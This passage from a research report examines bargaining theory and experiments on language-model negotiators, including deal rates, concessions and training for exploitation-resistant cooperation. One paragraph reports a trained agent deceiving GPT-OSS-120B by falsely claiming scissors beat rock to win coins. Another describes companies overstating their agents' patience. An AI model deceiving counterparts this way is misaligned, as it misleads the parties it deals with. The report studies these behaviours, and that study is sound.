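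Conceding slowly is a disadvantage. Only rational parties concede, so the longer party i holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. This probability grows at the rate λᵢ, and without a concession at the start it would reach 1 at time

Tᵢ = −ln(zᵢ)/λᵢ

A party that concedes slowly takes longer to convince its opponent. Both probabilities have to reach 1 at the same time, because a rational party gives up as soon as it is sure that its opponent is stubborn. If T₂ is longer than T₁, party 2 is therefore the weaker side and must sometimes concede at the very start. When it does not, its opponent becomes more suspicious that it is stubborn, which lets it catch up. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives the probability that the weaker party i concedes at once as

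1 − zᵢzⱼ^(−λᵢ/λⱼ)

### An example with demands of 0.6 and 0.7

Suppose party 1 demands 0.6 and party 2 demands 0.7. Both have a discount rate of 0.1 per month, and each has a 5% chance of being stubborn. The demands exceed the pie by 0.3, so

λ₁ = 0.1 × 0.4/0.3 ≈ 0.133 and λ₂ = 0.1 × 0.3/0.3 = 0.1

Party 1 would need about 22.5 months to convince party 2 that it is stubborn, and party 2 would need about 30 months to convince party 1. Party 2 is weaker, and it concedes at once with probability

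1 − 0.05 × 0.05^(−0.75) = 1 − 0.05^0.25 ≈ 0.53

This figure accounts for the 5% chance that party 2 is stubborn and cannot concede. If party 2 is rational, it concedes at once with probability 0.53/0.95, or about 0.55. If party 2 does not concede at once, the chance that it is stubborn rises from 5% to about 10.6%, and the war of attrition can last for up to 22.5 months. After that, only stubborn parties are left. In one case in 400, both parties are stubborn and never agree.

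A rational party 1 expects a payoff of 0.53 × 0.6 + 0.47 × 0.3 ≈ 0.46. A rational party 2 expects 0.4, the same as it would get by accepting party 1's demand immediately. The next table shows what happens when only the demand of party 2's stubborn type changes. These figures are an original calculation from the formulas above.

| Party 2's demand | Who may concede at once | With what probability | Rational party 1's payoff | Rational party 2's payoff |
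|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | party 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | neither | – | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | party 2 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | party 2 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Party 2 does best with the smallest demand in the table. It gains nothing by raising its demand above party 1's, because party 1 can pretend to be stubborn too and is more convincing when it asks for less.

If the parties are equally likely to be stubborn, party i is never the weaker side when it demands rⱼ/(rᵢ + rⱼ), whatever its opponent asks for. With equal discount rates, this share is one half. Abreu and Gul also show that if both probabilities of being stubborn shrink towards zero together, and enough different stubborn types are possible, delay disappears and the parties receive these shares. Insisting on half also held back greed in Ellingsen's populations, although the agents there had no reputations to build.

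### What a party loses when everyone knows it will give way

This protection requires that each party might be stubborn. Abreu and Gul extend a result from Roger Myerson's 1991 game theory textbook for the case where only one party might be. Suppose everyone knows that party 2 is rational, while party 1 is stubborn with some positive probability. If the time between offers is short enough, they agree almost immediately, and party 1 gets at least what its stubborn type demands. This holds however small the probability is and whichever party is more patient.

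Party 2 would hold out only if it expected a rational party 1 to give way eventually. But if party 1 keeps holding out, party 2 must eventually become convinced enough that party 1 won't give way, and give up. Just before then, even a rational party 1 would not concede, because it is about to win. Party 2 therefore has no reason to wait through that last stretch and should give up earlier. The same argument applies to that earlier time, and so on, so party 2 should give up at the start.

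The formula for an immediate concession gives the same answer, because the probability that party 2 concedes at once rises to 1 as z₂ falls to zero. If party 1 could be any of several stubborn types, it can imitate the greediest. Abreu and Gul prove that as z₂ falls to zero and everything else stays fixed, a rational party 1's payoff approaches the largest demand made by any of its stubborn types.

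A small chance of being stubborn can greatly increase a party's payoff. Suppose party 1 demands 0.9 and has a 5% chance of being stubborn, party 2 demands half, and both discount rates are again 0.1. The formulas give the following payoffs for a rational party 2.

| Probability that party 2 is stubborn about half | Rational party 2's payoff |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 0.42 |
| one in a million | 0.18 |
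| 0 | 0.10 |

A one-in-a-thousand chance gives party 2 most of the benefit of a one-in-twenty chance. Nobody should take the exact figures literally, since they depend on both parties knowing these tiny probabilities and drawing every inference from them. But *Reputational Bargaining With Minimal Knowledge of Rationality* (Wolitzky, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion with much weaker assumptions about what the parties know of each other. In its model, players announce how they will bargain and may then become committed to it. A player with a 10% chance of becoming committed can guarantee itself 30% of the pie, and one with a 0.1% chance can guarantee itself 13%. Both figures fit the formula 1/(1 − ln z), where z is the probability of commitment, so the guaranteed share falls slowly as commitment becomes less likely.

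An agent with a public norm-adaptive policy is in the same position as the party that everyone knows to be rational, at least for the norms on its list. A counterpart can read the list, choose the norm that favors it most and insist on it. The agent only has to believe that the counterpart might be stubborn. In Bach or Stravinsky, player 2 would insist on Stravinsky, and player 1's agent would give way almost at once. The agent concedes no more than it does after a few missed concerts, but when its policy is public, every counterpart knows in advance that insisting will work.

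The list also limits the damage. If the agent's policy shows that it will never accept a norm outside the list, a counterpart has nothing to gain by demanding one. The agent's loss depends mostly on the worst norm it has agreed to accept.

A bargainer can keep a reputation for stubbornness without keeping its whole policy secret. In Abreu and Gul's model, both parties know the probability that each is stubborn, but not whether the other actually is. A company could announce that one in twenty of its agents will never accept less than half, provided nobody can tell which ones. The announcement would have to be true, and the stubborn agents would sometimes lose deals that a flexible agent would have made. A company that publishes every agent's code cannot use this method unless the code randomly sets whether each agent is stubborn and the result stays private.

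If both companies publish policies that are certain to adapt, neither can exploit a reputation for stubbornness, so the result for one possibly stubborn party no longer applies. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the standard model of bargaining without stubborn types, the parties agree immediately and the more patient one gets more. Each company would still like the other to publish such a policy while its own remains in some doubt, just as each principal in the earlier game wanted the other side's agent to adapt.

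All these predictions depend on how stubborn types get their demands. Abreu and Gul's stubborn types cannot choose what to demand. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2022) lets them choose their opening demand, after which they cannot back down. When stubborn types are rare, any feasible payoff and any length of delay can then arise in equilibrium, because a demand can now affect how stubborn a party seems. If people believe that only a stubborn party would ask for 0.6, asking for 0.6 gives a party a stronger reputation for stubbornness than asking for 0.5, and different beliefs support different outcomes.

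Sanktjohanser's assumption seems to better fit a company that builds a stubborn agent, because the company decides what the agent will insist on. Abreu and Gul's assumption fits an agent that learned a fixed norm by accident in training. LOLA agents settled on different conventions in different training runs, which suggests that accidental stubbornness does occur. A market could easily contain both kinds of agent, so the precise shares in the examples above are less reliable than the conclusion that a party known to be flexible loses to one that might not be.

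### Whether people imitate stubborn bargainers

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in a laboratory. Subjects first stated their demands. If the demands were incompatible, they repeatedly chose whether to hold out or give in. When the researchers introduced stubborn types into some of the games, subjects imitated those types' demands, as the theory predicts. The researchers also found what they call complementary types, people who opened by asking for only what a stubborn type would leave them. Such people make it more profitable to imitate stubborn types.

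*The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) used a richer game in which people could change their demands over time. In Oslo and Copenhagen, 392 students played 2,180 games. Two players took turns making offers, and the pie shrank by 10% after each round. In some sessions, a quarter of a student's opponents were robots that always demanded 70% and never accepted less. The students knew this but could not tell during a game whether they were facing a robot.

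Heggedal and colleagues also varied whether a player could walk away. In half of the treatments, either player could end the negotiation on their turn, and each then received a third of the pie, slightly more than the 30% a robot would leave. A rational player would therefore walk away rather than concede to a demand of 70%, so imitating a robot should gain nothing. The table gives the share of opening demands above two thirds, excluding each subject's first three games.

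| | Players could not walk away | Players could walk away |
|---|---|---|
| **Some opponents were robots** | about 45% | 13% |
| **No robots** | 11% | 10% |

When subjects might be facing robots and could not walk away, almost all the demands in this range were exactly 70%, the same as the robots'. Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10–13% of subjects were stubborn by nature, because they kept making demands that opponents usually rejected. That leaves about a third of subjects who imitated the robots for gain. Without robots, or with the option to walk away, most opening demands were close to an equal split, so many people preferred an even split but gave it up when imitating the robots was profitable.

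Heggedal and colleagues suggest that the figure was low without robots because people did not share a clear idea of what a stubborn person would demand. Some subjects were stubborn by nature, so the others had somebody to imitate, but a claim to 70% is convincing only if the other side expects stubborn people to ask for 70%. Robots with a fixed and well-known demand created that shared expectation.

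A widely used AI negotiator with a fixed demand might do the same in a real market. Once people know that a popular agent never accepts less than 70%, anyone else, whether a human or a flexible agent, can ask for 70% and may pass for that agent. This extrapolates from an experiment in which students played for about 24 to 32 euros, and companies choosing how to train their agents may think harder or have more at stake. But the experiment suggests that the number of strategic demanders depends on both how many stubborn agents there are and which ones are well known.

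The option to walk away reduced imitation but did not make the players better off overall. Some subjects walked away when accepting an unequal offer would have paid them more, apparently because they disliked the inequality. These refusals cancelled out the benefit of faster agreements. In the concert game, walking away would give no protection, since player 1 gets less from it than from conceding.

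Evolution may not remove stubborn bargainers either. Heggedal and colleagues cite a result by Abreu and Sethi (2003) that stubborn types can survive if rational players' greater sophistication reduces their payoffs even slightly and the initial population includes stubborn types with compatible demands. A market that starts with a few stubborn agents could therefore keep both those agents and the incentive to imitate them.

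### When a court can tell a justified demand from a bluff

In all these models, a demander can benefit from being mistaken for a stubborn type. The natural response is to find someone who can check whether the demander really is stubborn. Ekmekci and Zhang (2024), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, add an outside judge, such as a court or arbitrator, to Abreu and Gul's model. Each party is either justified and never accepts less than its demand, or unjustified and can demand and accept whatever benefits it most. The judge can tell which type each party is and rules for a justified party against an unjustified one.

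Player 1 can challenge player 2 with an ultimatum to concede or go to court. A justified player 1 does so whenever it gets the opportunity, which arises at random at rate γ₁. An unjustified player 1 can bluff at any time. Player 2 responds to a challenge by either conceding or defending its claim in court. The amount in dispute is D = a₁ + a₂ − 1. A challenge costs player 1 a fraction c₁ of D, and defending costs player 2 a fraction k₂ of D.

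The costs determine how often an unjustified player 1 bluffs. If the court always rules against an unjustified challenger, an unjustified player 2 that defends its claim pays k₂D and wins D if the challenge is a bluff. It is then indifferent between defending and giving way when the probability of a bluff is exactly k₂. If bluffs were rarer, player 2 would always give way, and player 1 would bluff more. If they were more common, player 2 would always defend, and bluffing would be unprofitable. So when defending costs a fifth of the amount in dispute, one ultimatum in five is a bluff. Bluffing stops once player 2 has held out long enough that the probability it is justified reaches 1 − c₁.

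A judge who can identify every unjustified claim therefore doesn't deter all of them, because going to court costs something. The parties still concede at the same rates as in Abreu and Gul's model, but access to a court changes how quickly player 1 builds a reputation. A justified player 1 would go to court at its first opportunity, so one that keeps negotiating instead looks less likely to be justified. An unjustified player 1 can still gain from access to a court, but only if its opponent initially thinks its chance of being justified is neither very low nor very high, and sometimes not even then.

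When justified parties are very rare, access to a court never helps an unjustified player 1 and may hurt it. If many different demands are possible, player 1's share approaches

r₂/(max{r₁, γ₁} + r₂)

When both discount rates are 0.1 and there is no court, player 1 gets half. If a justified player 1 would get opportunities to go to court at a rate of 0.3, an unjustified player 1's share falls to 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1), or a quarter. An unchecked claim looks more suspicious when it would be easier to have a good claim checked.

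This may help agents be flexible without rewarding pretence. If a demander doesn't submit its claim to a judge, an adaptive agent could treat that as evidence that the demand is strategic. It would still be hard to find a judge who can recognise a justified claim. A court in a patent dispute can examine who invented what, but a judge deciding whether an agent sincerely holds an egalitarian norm would need evidence about why the agent's developer chose that norm.

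Identifying strategic demanders also does not settle a dispute between two sincere parties. Ekmekci and Zhang leave open what happens when both sides are justified, because that outcome does not affect how unjustified parties behave. A utilitarian agent that insists on Bach and an egalitarian one that insists on Stravinsky could both pass a test of sincerity, and a judge would still need its own norm to choose between them.

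## Whether language-model negotiators show the trade-off

If the theory applies to language models, accommodating negotiators should reach more deals but get worse terms from counterparts that insist. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give fairly good evidence that friendlier agents reach more deals. The evidence about terms is less direct, because most of the experiments don't compare how flexible and firm agents do against the same tough counterpart.

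### Friendly agents reach more deals on worse terms

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran an international competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents all ran on the same model and took part in 180,098 negotiations. Some were about the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Others were about a rental or employment contract with several open issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and firmness).

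Warm agents reached deals significantly more often. In the contract negotiations, they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents, while dominant agents earned more. Warm agents still did better overall because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal. Dominant agents also did better in the chair negotiations, even counting those that failed.

Language-model negotiators could gain less by being too tough. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, which was instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. It gained little because other agents routinely walked away. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value, so an agent can be friendly without offering generous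 terms.

The competition fits the theory only loosely. The main analysis relates each agent's results to its own warmth and dominance but not its counterpart's, so it doesn't show whether warm agents lost most to dominant ones. Warm agents may also have reached deals in difficult negotiations that others abandoned, which would lower their average points per deal even if they conceded no more than other agents in the same situation. And since each negotiation was a one-off, no agent could build a reputation for insisting.

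Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if treated badly (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). Both players in the concert game have poor alternatives, so a demander there risks less by being unpleasant than most agents in the competition did.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measured concessions directly by having several models buy and sell against the same five opponents. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, giving up 67% of its remaining surplus per round, and got the smallest share of any buyer, 24.3%. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up 43% per round and kept 72.6% of the surplus, but it reached a deal in only 91.7% of its negotiations, the lowest rate of any seller. OpenAI's o3 did well on both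 share of the surplus and deal rate by opening with a high demand and then conceding enough to close. Better timing can improve an agent's terms without losing it deals, at least against opponents that aren't trying to exploit its flexibility.

### Recent models nearly always reach a deal

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each. A program chose the counterpart's offers, and GPT-5.2 put them into words but could not change them. The program had a private price limit, a hidden level of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The table shows how some of the models and two simple programs did when a deal was possible. With each offer, the simple programs conceded a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their own limit.

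| Negotiator | Deals reached | Average share of the available gain per deal |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% |
| Program conceding 30% per offer | 99.9% | 39% |
| Program conceding 1% per offer | 92.2% | 30% |

GLM-5.1 and Doubao fit the expected trade-off. Among recent models, GLM-5.1 reached the fewest deals and got the best terms, while Doubao reached the most deals and got the worst terms. The overall pattern is much weaker. Across the 12 models other than GPT-4o-mini, the correlation between deal rate and share per deal is about −0.5, but only about −0.2 without GLM-5.1 (calculated for this report from the published averages). GPT-4o-mini did badly on both measures. The program that conceded more slowly also did worse on both, so firmness alone doesn't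 guarantee good terms.

Of the six types of counterpart, most models got the least from the one that played hardball and sent pressuring messages. This alone doesn't show that the models are exploitable, because any negotiator should expect to get less from a tougher opponent. To test for exploitability, researchers would have to check whether firmer models lost less to the same opponent, and whether that opponent would have settled for less if the model had held out.

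The models gave away some of their gains, but they almost never agreed to a loss. In a third of the negotiations, no price could suit both sides, and the 13 models together made only one deal in those 7,800.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a similarly high deal rate when models negotiated with each other, with agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and the buyer knew more about customer demand. How the agents divided the surplus depended on which company had made them. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models.

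These averages look like three different norms for dividing the gains between buyer and seller, but they seem to be habits that the models give up when a counterpart bargains for a different split. Only about 110 of the 9,840 negotiations, including those between copies of the same model, ended without a deal. Negotiations between different companies' models should have failed often if the models had held to their norms as firmly as the fixed-norm agents in the 2021 reinforcement-learning experiments. When the strongest Qwen model sold to other companies' models, it kept only 27% of the surplus.

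Disagreements still delayed the agents, who took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. The delay reduced the achievable surplus by 21–34%, depending on how heavily the experiment penalised waiting. Stronger models took more rounds than weaker ones and used them to find more efficient contracts, so not all of the delay came from conflicts over the split.

Liang and Xu also found a way for companies to profit from the other side's flexibility. Each agent's instructions stated how patient it was, and both sides knew these figures. Differences in stated patience accounted for 90% of the variation in surplus shares that the experiment's design produced. A company can tell its agent to act more patiently than the company's real costs of delay justify, much as the firms in Kolumbus and Nisan's example reported false costs to their own agents. The best setting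 depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so claiming more patience wasn't always best.

Liang and Xu's results show that current models rarely reach an impasse with one another. They can't show how much a counterpart could gain by insisting on a particular idea of fairness, because the study included no such counterparts.

### Conceding without following a norm

A norm-adaptive agent can refuse demands that fit no norm on its list. An agreeable agent concedes under pressure, and an unskilled agent concedes because it misjudges its position. All three may reach many deals on poor terms, so researchers can't distinguish them by deal rates and surplus shares.

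Researchers can make a language model more agreeable with a short instruction. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), language models assigned different personalities negotiated over a refund. Agents told to be agreeable had conceded more than 40% of the full refund by the end, while those told to be disagreeable stayed below 10% for most of the conversation. The agreeable agents also settled more often. The measure of concessions does not account for whether the other side had a fair claim.

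Models can also react to tone alone. In TERMS-Bench, the counterpart's offers did not depend on its wording, but all 13 models gained less when the wording revealed its attitude. The loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the available gain and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly messages led the models to concede too much, while pressure made their behaviour brittle. A counterpart could therefore use friendly messages to win concessions without mentioning fairness.

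Weaker models make more basic mistakes. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people bargaining over a price settled at about $230,000, halfway between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended to settle at $225,000, the seller's minimum, whichever side they were on. Some models playing the seller revealed this minimum early, despite instructions not to. A seller that accepts its minimum gives the buyer the whole surplus, which isn't the fair split under any norm in the concert game. Liang and Xu found that the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest.

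Skill only partly explains who gets the better terms. Liang and Xu found that replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%, which suggests that skill helps a little. But the strongest Qwen model did worst as a seller to other companies' models, though it was a capable negotiator by other measures. Its low share may reflect a habit of favouring buyers, which a counterpart could exploit just as well as a lack of skill.

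Sometimes models seem to agree only because they fall back on the same norm. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini in a game where two agents shared resources for their projects. In 12.5% of rounds, both agents asked for the same quantity of a shared resource. Nearly half of those rounds had an inefficient outcome, because the agents' projects needed different amounts and an unequal division would have produced more. Dividing equally lets agents avoid arguing about fairness, but it also means they don't find out what the other side needs. Even if it sounds cooperative, an agent that can only split everything equally is following a fixed norm.

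### Training a model to cooperate without being exploited

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried to train agents that cooperate with cooperative partners but do not lose much to greedy ones. They first trained several families of open models with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent maximises its own payoff. The models became greedy in all three games tested, even when they had started out fairly cooperative.

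One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In another, two agents divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently, and each could see the other's values. Each agent asked for a quantity of each item, and if the requests exceeded the supply, the agents received shares in proportion to their requests.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, added messages and private information. In each round, the agents drew hands of rock, paper or scissors. A coin was worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, but neither could see the other's hand. Each agent sent one message, then said how many of the ten coins it wanted. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5 points per round. If they report their hands honestly and give all the coins to whoever values them more, each averages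 50.

Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment, adapted from work with small neural networks. An agent's advantage at turn t, written Aₜ, measures how much better its action did than it would normally expect from that situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage with

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ (over k < t) γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

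where A² is the other agent's advantage, γ gives less weight to events further apart in time, and β sets the strength of the added term. If agent 1 has been doing well recently, the sum is positive, and training favours actions that also help agent 2. If agent 1 has been doing badly, the sum is negative, and training discourages such actions. The result resembles tit-for-tat, although nobody programs the agent to follow that rule.

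The table gives average payoffs per round for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The greedy and cooperative agents followed fixed rules in the item game. In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues trained the greedy agents to maximise their own payoff and the cooperative agents to maximise the joint payoff.

| Pairing | Dividing items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
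| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |

The agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost only slightly more against a greedy partner than another greedy agent would have. They also got much of the benefit of cooperation when paired with each other. But they exploited partners that always cooperated, so the training made them reciprocate rather than aim for a fair outcome.

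Piche and colleagues then tested the agents against opponents that could learn. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B that had little time to reason learned to exploit it in Trust-and-Split. In some conversations, the new agent falsely said that scissors beat rock and claimed the coins on that basis, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single training run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent found no profitable way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

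This is the most encouraging result so far for building agents that are both cooperative and hard to exploit. But the games leave little room for honest disagreement about fairness, so the result doesn't refute the argument that robustness and exploitability conflict. In Trust-and-Split, both agents are equally likely to have the winning hand, so giving the coins to whoever values them more maximises the total and also treats the agents equally over time. As in the symmetric concert game, the same choice is best under each of the common welfare functions. An agent can therefore treat a partner that takes more as a cheat, with little risk of punishing one that holds a different reasonable norm.

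In a game with unequal stakes, the same training might produce an agent that punishes its partner for following another norm, as the utilitarian amTFT(w) agent did in the asymmetric Coin Game. Piche and colleagues paired agents only with partners from the matching training run, so their tests would not reveal this problem or show whether agents from separate runs would cooperate.

The training was not fully reliable, as two of the eight runs ended with greedy agents. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text. Training also requires knowing both agents' payoffs, though the finished agent can play without them. Companies that train rival negotiators might not want to share that information.

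### Tests of whether models lock in bad commitments

A model may also cause trouble before bargaining starts, by recommending a commitment that rules out a later agreement. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems each build a successor that must demand 60% of a contested resource. If neither can check the other's commitment in time, both may lock in their demands before discovering that the two are incompatible. Each could promise to drop its demand if the demands turn out to be incompatible, but that would give the other a reason to demand more, so each may decide to keep its commitment unconditional.

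The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on conflict between AI systems, is developing evaluations for this sort of mistake. They concern safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center sets out several failures to look for:

- A model recommends or makes a commitment that could rule out such improvements later, including when a user asks for one.
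- It fails to suggest an improvement in a situation where one is clearly advisable.
- It misunderstands the idea after reading an explanation, or rejects it because of a clear error about the other side's incentives.
- It expresses too much confidence about questions that experts still dispute.
- It makes a high-stakes decision without looking into these options, although it has the time and tools to do so.

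DiGiovanni proposes starting with conversations, then moving to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then to more elaborate simulations. The evaluations would also test whether a model's behaviour improves with simple measures, such as giving it reading material on the subject. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) discusses how to run the tests and which behaviour counts as unambiguously bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports that researchers have done initial work on models' willingness to make such commitments, but that limited staff capacity is slowing progress.

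DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well results from current models will carry over to future ones. Even a model that passed every test could be easy to exploit, because it might avoid all premature commitments and then accept whatever the other side demanded.

### An experiment that would test the trade-off directly

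None of these studies varies the set of fairness norms an agent accepts while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could do this with a contract that has unequal stakes, such as a business version of the concert game. Every agent would run on the same model, so that differences in skill did not affect the results. Researchers would give the agent in player 1's position one, two or three acceptable norms and a rule for switching between them, and pair it with the following counterparts:

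- a sincere follower of one norm, which keeps to it even in roles where it would gain from another
- a strategic demander, which insists on the most profitable norm but backs down if it comes to believe that insisting will fail
- a strategic demander that has also read the agent's list of norms
- a counterpart that demands a division that no norm on the list supports

The researchers would record deal rates, delays and each side's payoff separately for each type of counterpart. For comparison, they would run the same tests on an agent with no list and an instruction to be agreeable. A longer list producing more deals with sincere counterparts and worse terms from strategic ones would be direct evidence of the trade-off. If the agent also accepted unsupported demands, it would be conceding for some other reason.

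The results would also help a company decide how flexible to make its agent. Suppose every counterpart in the concert game starts by insisting on Stravinsky, and delay reduces the payoffs only slightly. Player 1 gets 2 by switching to Stravinsky. Insisting on Bach gets Player 1 4 if the counterpart backs down and 0 if it never does, so switching is better only if more than half of the counterparts would never back down.

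That proportion may change as people learn how flexible other agents are. Vaccaro and colleagues let participants revise their instructions once, after a preliminary round. A longer competition with several revisions could test whether people write more demanding instructions when other agents are flexible, as Ellingsen's model predicts.

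## Accepting unfair terms only when the demander also loses

A bargaining agent can give way some of the time instead of always or never. Suppose player 1's principal thinks Bach is the fair choice, with payoffs of (4, 1), but player 2 always chooses Stravinsky. If player 1's agent joins player 2 at slightly fewer than half of the concerts and chooses Bach for the rest, player 2 averages slightly less than the 1 it would get by accepting Bach, so a strategic demander has no reason to insist. A sincere egalitarian may insist anyway, and then both players average about 1, compared with 0 if neither ever gives way.

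Under such a policy, the agent concedes as often as it can without rewarding the demand. A counterpart gets no more by insisting on its own norm than by following the agent's, which meets the condition that follows from Stastny and colleagues' argument. The trade-off remains, since the pair still misses about half of the concerts when player 2 is sincere.

### Unfair deals that do not reward the demander

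*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* gives the general rule of accepting unfair terms only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair deal. In Yudkowsky's four-round prisoner's dilemma, the first agent thinks (12, 12) is fair, and both agents get 8 without a deal. Suppose the second agent thinks (11, 13) is fair. If both follow the rule, they respond to possible deals as follows.

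| Deal | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12 | accepts | refuses |
| 11, 13 | refuses | accepts |
| 9, 14 | refuses | accepts |
| 10, 11 | accepts | accepts |

Accepting (11, 13) would reward the second agent for its view of fairness. At (10, 11) it gets 1 less than at (12, 12), so nobody would adopt that view to gain from it. The second agent can reason in the same way about the first, which gets 10 instead of the 11 it would have got at (11, 13). Both agents think (10, 11) is unfair but prefer it to (8, 8). The deal is still wasteful, since both would get more at either (12, 12) or (11, 13).

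Under the second part of the rule, when bargaining fails, an agent should do worse than its no-deal payoff only if the other side also does worse than its own. This rules out paying a blackmailer.

An agent needs more than one fallback because it doesn't know how far its counterpart's idea of fairness will differ from its own. Yudkowsky suggests a list that starts with the fair deal and gets steadily worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), ... The list should stop well before the no-deal payoffs if the terms become too lopsided. The other agent makes its own list in the same way. If it thinks (94, 106) is fair, its list might continue with (93, 104) and (92, 102). Both lists reach (88, 94) after six steps, and the agents settle there.

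The size of the steps matters a lot. In these lists, the other side must lose half a point for each point the agent falls short of its fair payoff. The table, calculated for this report, shows where the agents settle when both use this penalty and when both use the same smaller one.

| Penalty per point | Second agent thinks (100, 100) is fair | Second agent thinks (94, 106) is fair | Second agent thinks (88, 112) is fair |
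|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100, 100 | 88, 94 | 76, 88 |
| 0.1 | 100, 100 | 93.3, 99.3 | 86.7, 98.7 |
| 0 | 100, 100 | 94, 100 | 88, 100 |

With a penalty of 0.5, the second agent loses 6 points by claiming that (94, 106) is fair and 12 points by claiming that (88, 112) is fair. The first agent loses twice as much in each case. A heavy penalty deters skewed claims, but it also causes large losses when the other side is sincere.

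Yudkowsky adds that an agent should not tailor its list to the counterpart in a way that rewards skewed claims. If the first agent started its list at (94, 106) whenever the second called that fair, the second would get 106 instead of 100 by saying so. A norm-adaptive policy has this weakness. Even a lighter penalty for counterparts that seem sincere would give strategic demanders a reason to seem sincere. An agent that uses the same list for everyone doesn't need to work out why its counterpart is insisting.

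### Accepting at random

Some disputes offer no deal that is slightly worse for both sides. An agent can then accept the unfair deal itself, but only with some probability. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested accepting (11, 13) 80% of the time. The second agent then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair deal, and the first expects 10.4. In general, a demander gains nothing if the agent accepts with probability

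p = (fair payoff − no-deal payoff) / (demanded payoff − no-deal payoff)

where all the payoffs are the demander's.

Yudkowsky later used this idea in a science-fiction novel, setting the acceptance probability slightly below p so that an unfair demand leaves the demander strictly worse off. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates the idea with a pie of 10, a fair share of 5, and a payoff of zero if there is no deal.

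| Demand | Agent accepts with probability just under | Demander expects just under | Agent expects just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6 (83%) | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 5/7 (71%) | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 5/8 (63%) | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 5/9 (56%) | 5 | 0.56 |

The shortfall should grow with the demand, so that asking for 8 is slightly worse for the demander than asking for 6.

How much the agent loses by following the rule depends on who is making the demand. The next table compares the rule with two simpler policies. The sincere demander thinks 6 is fair and always asks for it. The strategic demander knows the agent's policy and asks for whatever gives the demander the highest payoff. The table lists the agent's expected payoff first.

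| Agent's policy | Sincere demander of 6 | Strategic demander |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any demand up to 8 | 4, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Refuse any demand above 5 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Accept unfair demands at random | 3.33, 5 | 5, 5 |

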